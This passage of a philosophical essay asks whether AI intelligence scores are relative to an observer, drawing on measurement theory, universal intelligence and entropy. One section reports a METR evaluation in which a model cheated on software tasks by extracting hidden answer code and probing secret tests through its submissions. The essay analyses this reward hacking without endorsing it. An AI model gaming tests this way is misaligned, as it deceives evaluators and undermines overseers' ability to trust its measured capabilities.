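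Food is a better comparison, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi used in a 2014 letter to The New York Review of Books. He complained that Searle sorts everything into the relative and the absolute, when many phenomena are relational. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, but the answer isn't arbitrary, since sand is never food. We could add that grass is better food than meat for a cow and worse for a cat, so the ranking changes with the eater. In his published reply, Searle insisted that information always depends on conscious minds, but he didn't discuss food. He therefore left out the most useful part of the example, which is that a cow can live on grass whatever anyone believes about grass. So a property can depend on something outside its owner without depending on anyone's interpretation.

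If we allow every universal reference machine, no agent is like sand, with a poor score for every observer. Even an agent that always does nothing scores close to the maximum on a machine with a suitably dogmatic prior. Allowing such machines is like allowing imaginary organisms that eat sand. Floridi's claim about sand is plausible because biology limits what organisms can digest. Universal intelligence would need a comparable limit on reference machines for any agent to score poorly for every observer.

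Relational properties are also easy to have. If a dog reminds Ann of her uncle, that is a fact about the dog, but we would learn more about this fact by studying Ann. So even if a score is a true relational fact about an agent, we still need to know how much of the score comes from the agent.

### What stays the same when the observer changes

Measurement theory, the study of what we can conclude from numbers assigned to things, has a stricter test. On the usual rule, a statement is meaningful only if no permissible change of scale can alter whether it is true. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in 1946 by the changes they permit. Temperature, for example, can be converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 68, so whether it is "twice as hot" depends on the scale. "The temperature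 rose twice as much today as yesterday" passes the test, because converting between the two scales doesn't change whether it is true.

If we treat a change of reference machine as a change of scale, neither the number 0.231 nor the claim "A is more intelligent than B" means anything by itself. No policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. So if two agents' rewards ever differ, each agent does better than the other in some environment. If every universal machine is permissible, a tester can choose one that gives nearly all the weight to either environment, and so can rank either agent first.

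The choice of machine affects the weights but not the rewards, so A's expected reward in the maze is 0.9 on both machines. "A does better than B in the maze" and "B does better than A at cards" are therefore meaningful claims, and a tester could report them without choosing a machine.

If fewer reference machines are permitted, more comparisons between agents hold regardless of which machine is used. A leads by 0.6 in the maze and B leads by 0.6 at cards, so A ranks higher on every machine that gives the maze more weight. But somebody has to decide which machines to permit. We know from physics that Celsius and Fahrenheit are equally good, but we have no comparable theory of which reference machines are natural.

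Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, look for a more stable quantity by arranging tasks in order of difficulty, $h$. Let $\psi(h)$ be a model's success rate on tasks of difficulty $h$, and let $m$ be the average difficulty, weighted by success. The spread of the model's successes, $S$, and its generality, $\Gamma$, are

$$S = \sqrt{\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,(h-m)^2\,dh} \qquad\qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

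Dhar and colleagues argue that an average score can hide whether a model fails on trivial tasks or only on the hardest ones, and that accounting for the spread gives quantities "invariant to task relabelling".

Renaming the tasks doesn't change a model's measured generality, but changing the difficulty scale does. Dhar and colleagues require only that difficulty rise with the resources a task needs, so the scale could be hours of work or hours squared. Suppose model P solves every task of up to 4 hours and nothing longer, while model Q solves only tasks of 5 to 8 hours. For unbroken ranges like these, a narrower range means a smaller spread and therefore more generality.

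| Difficulty scale | P's range | Q's range | More general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0 to 4 (width 4) | 5 to 8 (width 3) | Q |
| Hours squared | 0 to 16 (width 16) | 25 to 64 (width 39) | P |

By the rule from measurement theory, "Q is more general than P" isn't meaningful until someone has fixed the difficulty scale.

### Fewer environments

Restricting the environments instead of the machines can also recover a ranking. If the maze and the card game are the only environments, an agent that earns 0.95 in the maze and 0.4 at cards ranks above A on every machine, because it does better than A in both. A and B remain unranked, so this gives a partial order.

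Fewer pairs of agents can be ranked as the list of environments gets longer. If two agents were equally likely to win in each environment, and the results were independent, the chance that one of them would win in all of 10 environments is $2/2^{10}$, or 1 in 512. Pairs of real agents should be ranked more often than this, because an agent that learns well in one environment often learns well in others. But a single environment that favours the weaker agent leaves the pair unranked.

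We could also exclude environments with irreversible mistakes. Leike and Hutter's proof uses an environment where one wrong action permanently lowers the agent's reward. If an agent can always get from any state to any other, and we count only its average reward in the very long run, early mistakes don't affect its score. A learner that eventually finds the best behaviour in every such environment will then score at least as high as any other agent, however we weight the environments. Such learners exist, for example, when each environment has finitely many states and the agent can see which state it is in.

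This ranking doesn't depend on the reference machine, but it ignores learning speed, so a learner that needs an hour ties with one that needs a thousand years. The test also contains no cliffs, so it can't distinguish a careful robot from one that walks off them.

### Entropy and melting ice

Physicists have had a similar argument about entropy. One formula for it uses the probabilities $p_i$ of the possible microscopic arrangements of a system:

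$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

*Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy* (2024) names the physicist Edwin Jaynes as perhaps the most notable proponent of calling this quantity entropy. His approach is to choose the probabilities that maximize $H$ while fitting what we know about the system.

Jaynes imagined two varieties of argon that nobody can tell apart. Mixing them changes nothing that anyone can measure, so the entropy of mixing is zero. Then chemists invent a solvent, "whifnium", that dissolves only one variety. For them, mixing equal amounts raises the entropy by one bit per atom, and they can use the solvent to get up to about 1,700 joules of work per mole from the mixing at room temperature. The gases are the same, but the entropy depends on what the experimenter can do with them. Jaynes called entropy an anthropomorphic quantity for this reason.

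The obvious objection to the claim that entropy measures only our uncertainty is that ice melts regardless of what anyone knows. The claim seems to imply that an ice cube melts because we become less sure where its molecules are.

*Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) defends a notion of entropy that avoids this. The formula above gives the Gibbs entropy, which is a property of a probability distribution, whereas the Boltzmann entropy is a property of an individual system. It depends on how many microscopic arrangements look the same as the actual one on a large scale. The two entropies agree closely for a large system in equilibrium, but not necessarily for one that is still changing. The paper argues that in those cases the Boltzmann entropy, rather than the Gibbs entropy, corresponds to thermodynamic entropy.

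A tray of 100 coins shows the difference between Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy. Suppose two arrangements look the same if they have the same number of heads. Only one arrangement has all heads, so its Boltzmann entropy is 0 bits. About $10^{29}$ arrangements have 50 heads, so the Boltzmann entropy of each is about 96 bits. If the coins start as all heads and someone shakes the tray, the Boltzmann entropy will rise from 0 to roughly 96 bits whether or not anyone looks. An observer who films every coin and always knows the exact arrangement would give the tray a Gibbs entropy of 0 throughout.

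The Boltzmann entropy still depends on the choice to group the arrangements by number of heads, and a different grouping would give different values. But this choice is a parameter, and learning more about the coins doesn't change it. A defender of Jaynes could reply that his argon example also concerns a choice of variables, and doesn't imply that learning more about ice can melt it.

*Entropy and knowledge* takes the middle position that entropy makes no sense without a model of the system, but that two adequate models will always give the same entropy. Whether this covers the argon example depends on what "adequate" means. Until someone invents whifnium, a model with one kind of argon and a model with two predict the same heat and work but disagree about the entropy of mixing. Once someone does, only the model with two kinds is adequate.

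Scoring the chess program by its programmer's surprise is like using the Gibbs entropy of the observer who films the coins, and scoring it against random moves is like using the Boltzmann entropy. Someone still has to choose a baseline, as in the dispute over optimization power. Physicists can settle some choices between entropies by checking how much work they can extract. It is much less clear what would settle the choice of a baseline for intelligence.

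### Wrong even relative to the stated observer

A relative measurement can still be wrong. If an astronaut's scale on Mars shows 60 newtons for the 10-kilogram rock, the reading is wrong for Mars, even though weight depends on where it is measured. Likewise, the tester who overlooked the maze's short program on machine $U$ was wrong to report a tie between A and B, and choosing another machine afterwards wouldn't make his report true.

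Whether a score is correct depends on what it is relative to. The builder who overlooked the cleaner gave his robot 11 bits, which was correct if he meant relative to his beliefs about the room. If he meant relative to what happens in the room without the robot, the correct score was 2. Anyone can defend a score by making it relative to their own beliefs, but 9 of the builder's 11 bits come from his mistake, so the number is of little use to someone who wants to know about the robot.

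A recent evaluation shows both relativity and error on a large scale. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests.

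| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | — |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. Much of that difference depends on what the observer wants to know. Counting the cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, while counting it as success measures what it can get the marker to accept, and an observer might reasonably want to know either.

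Each answer can also be wrong. Under the standard method, any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success and makes the score too high. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval's upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If so, the observer can influence the model's behaviour as well as how it is marked.

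Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. The comparison suggests a faulty instrument, and METR did say that none of its numbers was a robust measurement. It considers 270 hours well beyond the range where its tasks are reliable. But the comparison leaves out that even a perfect set of tasks could give very different answers to the two questions about cheating.

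The ranking is also in doubt. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting its cheating as success might put it ahead of both, but a fair comparison would have to count their cheating the same way.

A time horizon of at least 5 hours is fairly safe under any of the three methods of counting the cheating, because both confidence intervals start at 5 hours or more and the remaining estimate is far higher. METR's judgement that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art doesn't depend on the counting method either, because METR based it on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

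### One capacity or many

Whether we should expect an agent's score to be the same for every observer depends partly on what we think intelligence is. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists claim that one universal process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Oldenburg and colleagues give universal intelligence as an example of this view, because adding up weighted rewards treats success in a maze and success at cards as amounts of the same thing. A realist could see the choice of reference machine as a technical problem with a correct solution that nobody has found yet.

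Pluralists deny all three claims. They would say that the total is meaningless on any machine, so there is no correct machine to look for. Intelligence would still not be a matter of opinion, since an ant either finds its way home or doesn't. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their "realism" combines two separable ideas, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. One could accept that every expected reward is a fact about an agent but deny that any particular total is special. On this view, there are many real abilities, which fits what stayed the same when the reference machine changed.

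A strict pluralist would object even to comparing rewards, because that assumes the agents face the same problem. If we say that an ant and a person walking home both solve a "path planning" problem, the pluralist would reply that this problem exists only for the analyst who describes them both. This is a good point about ants and people, but it is weaker for two programs in the same maze, because the tester designed the maze and gives both programs the same rewards for the same moves.

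Pluralism also has a drawback. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that other properties then become more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is in its environment, and how innovative it is compared with others. They call these criteria relational, but a relational property need not depend on an observer. For example, a fox is dangerous to a hen but not to a horse, regardless of what anyone thinks of foxes.

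People can also mix the two views. A researcher might believe that a single process underlies all intelligence but test each ability separately, because no universal measure is workable yet.

Dhar and colleagues would rather ask how well a system performs across many tasks than whether it is intelligent. They imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports, and it does well. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports, but the sports make incompatible demands, so no single quantity fits all three. Dhar and colleagues conclude that we can aim for breadth without assuming either a fixed list of tasks or a hidden capacity.

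That seems right, but their basic measure of breadth is an average over tasks, which depends on how the tasks are weighted. They ask for a "diverse and representative sample" of tasks, so someone has to decide what the sample should represent. A school that plays all three sports equally and a club that plays mostly polo could test the same two robots without error and still buy different ones.
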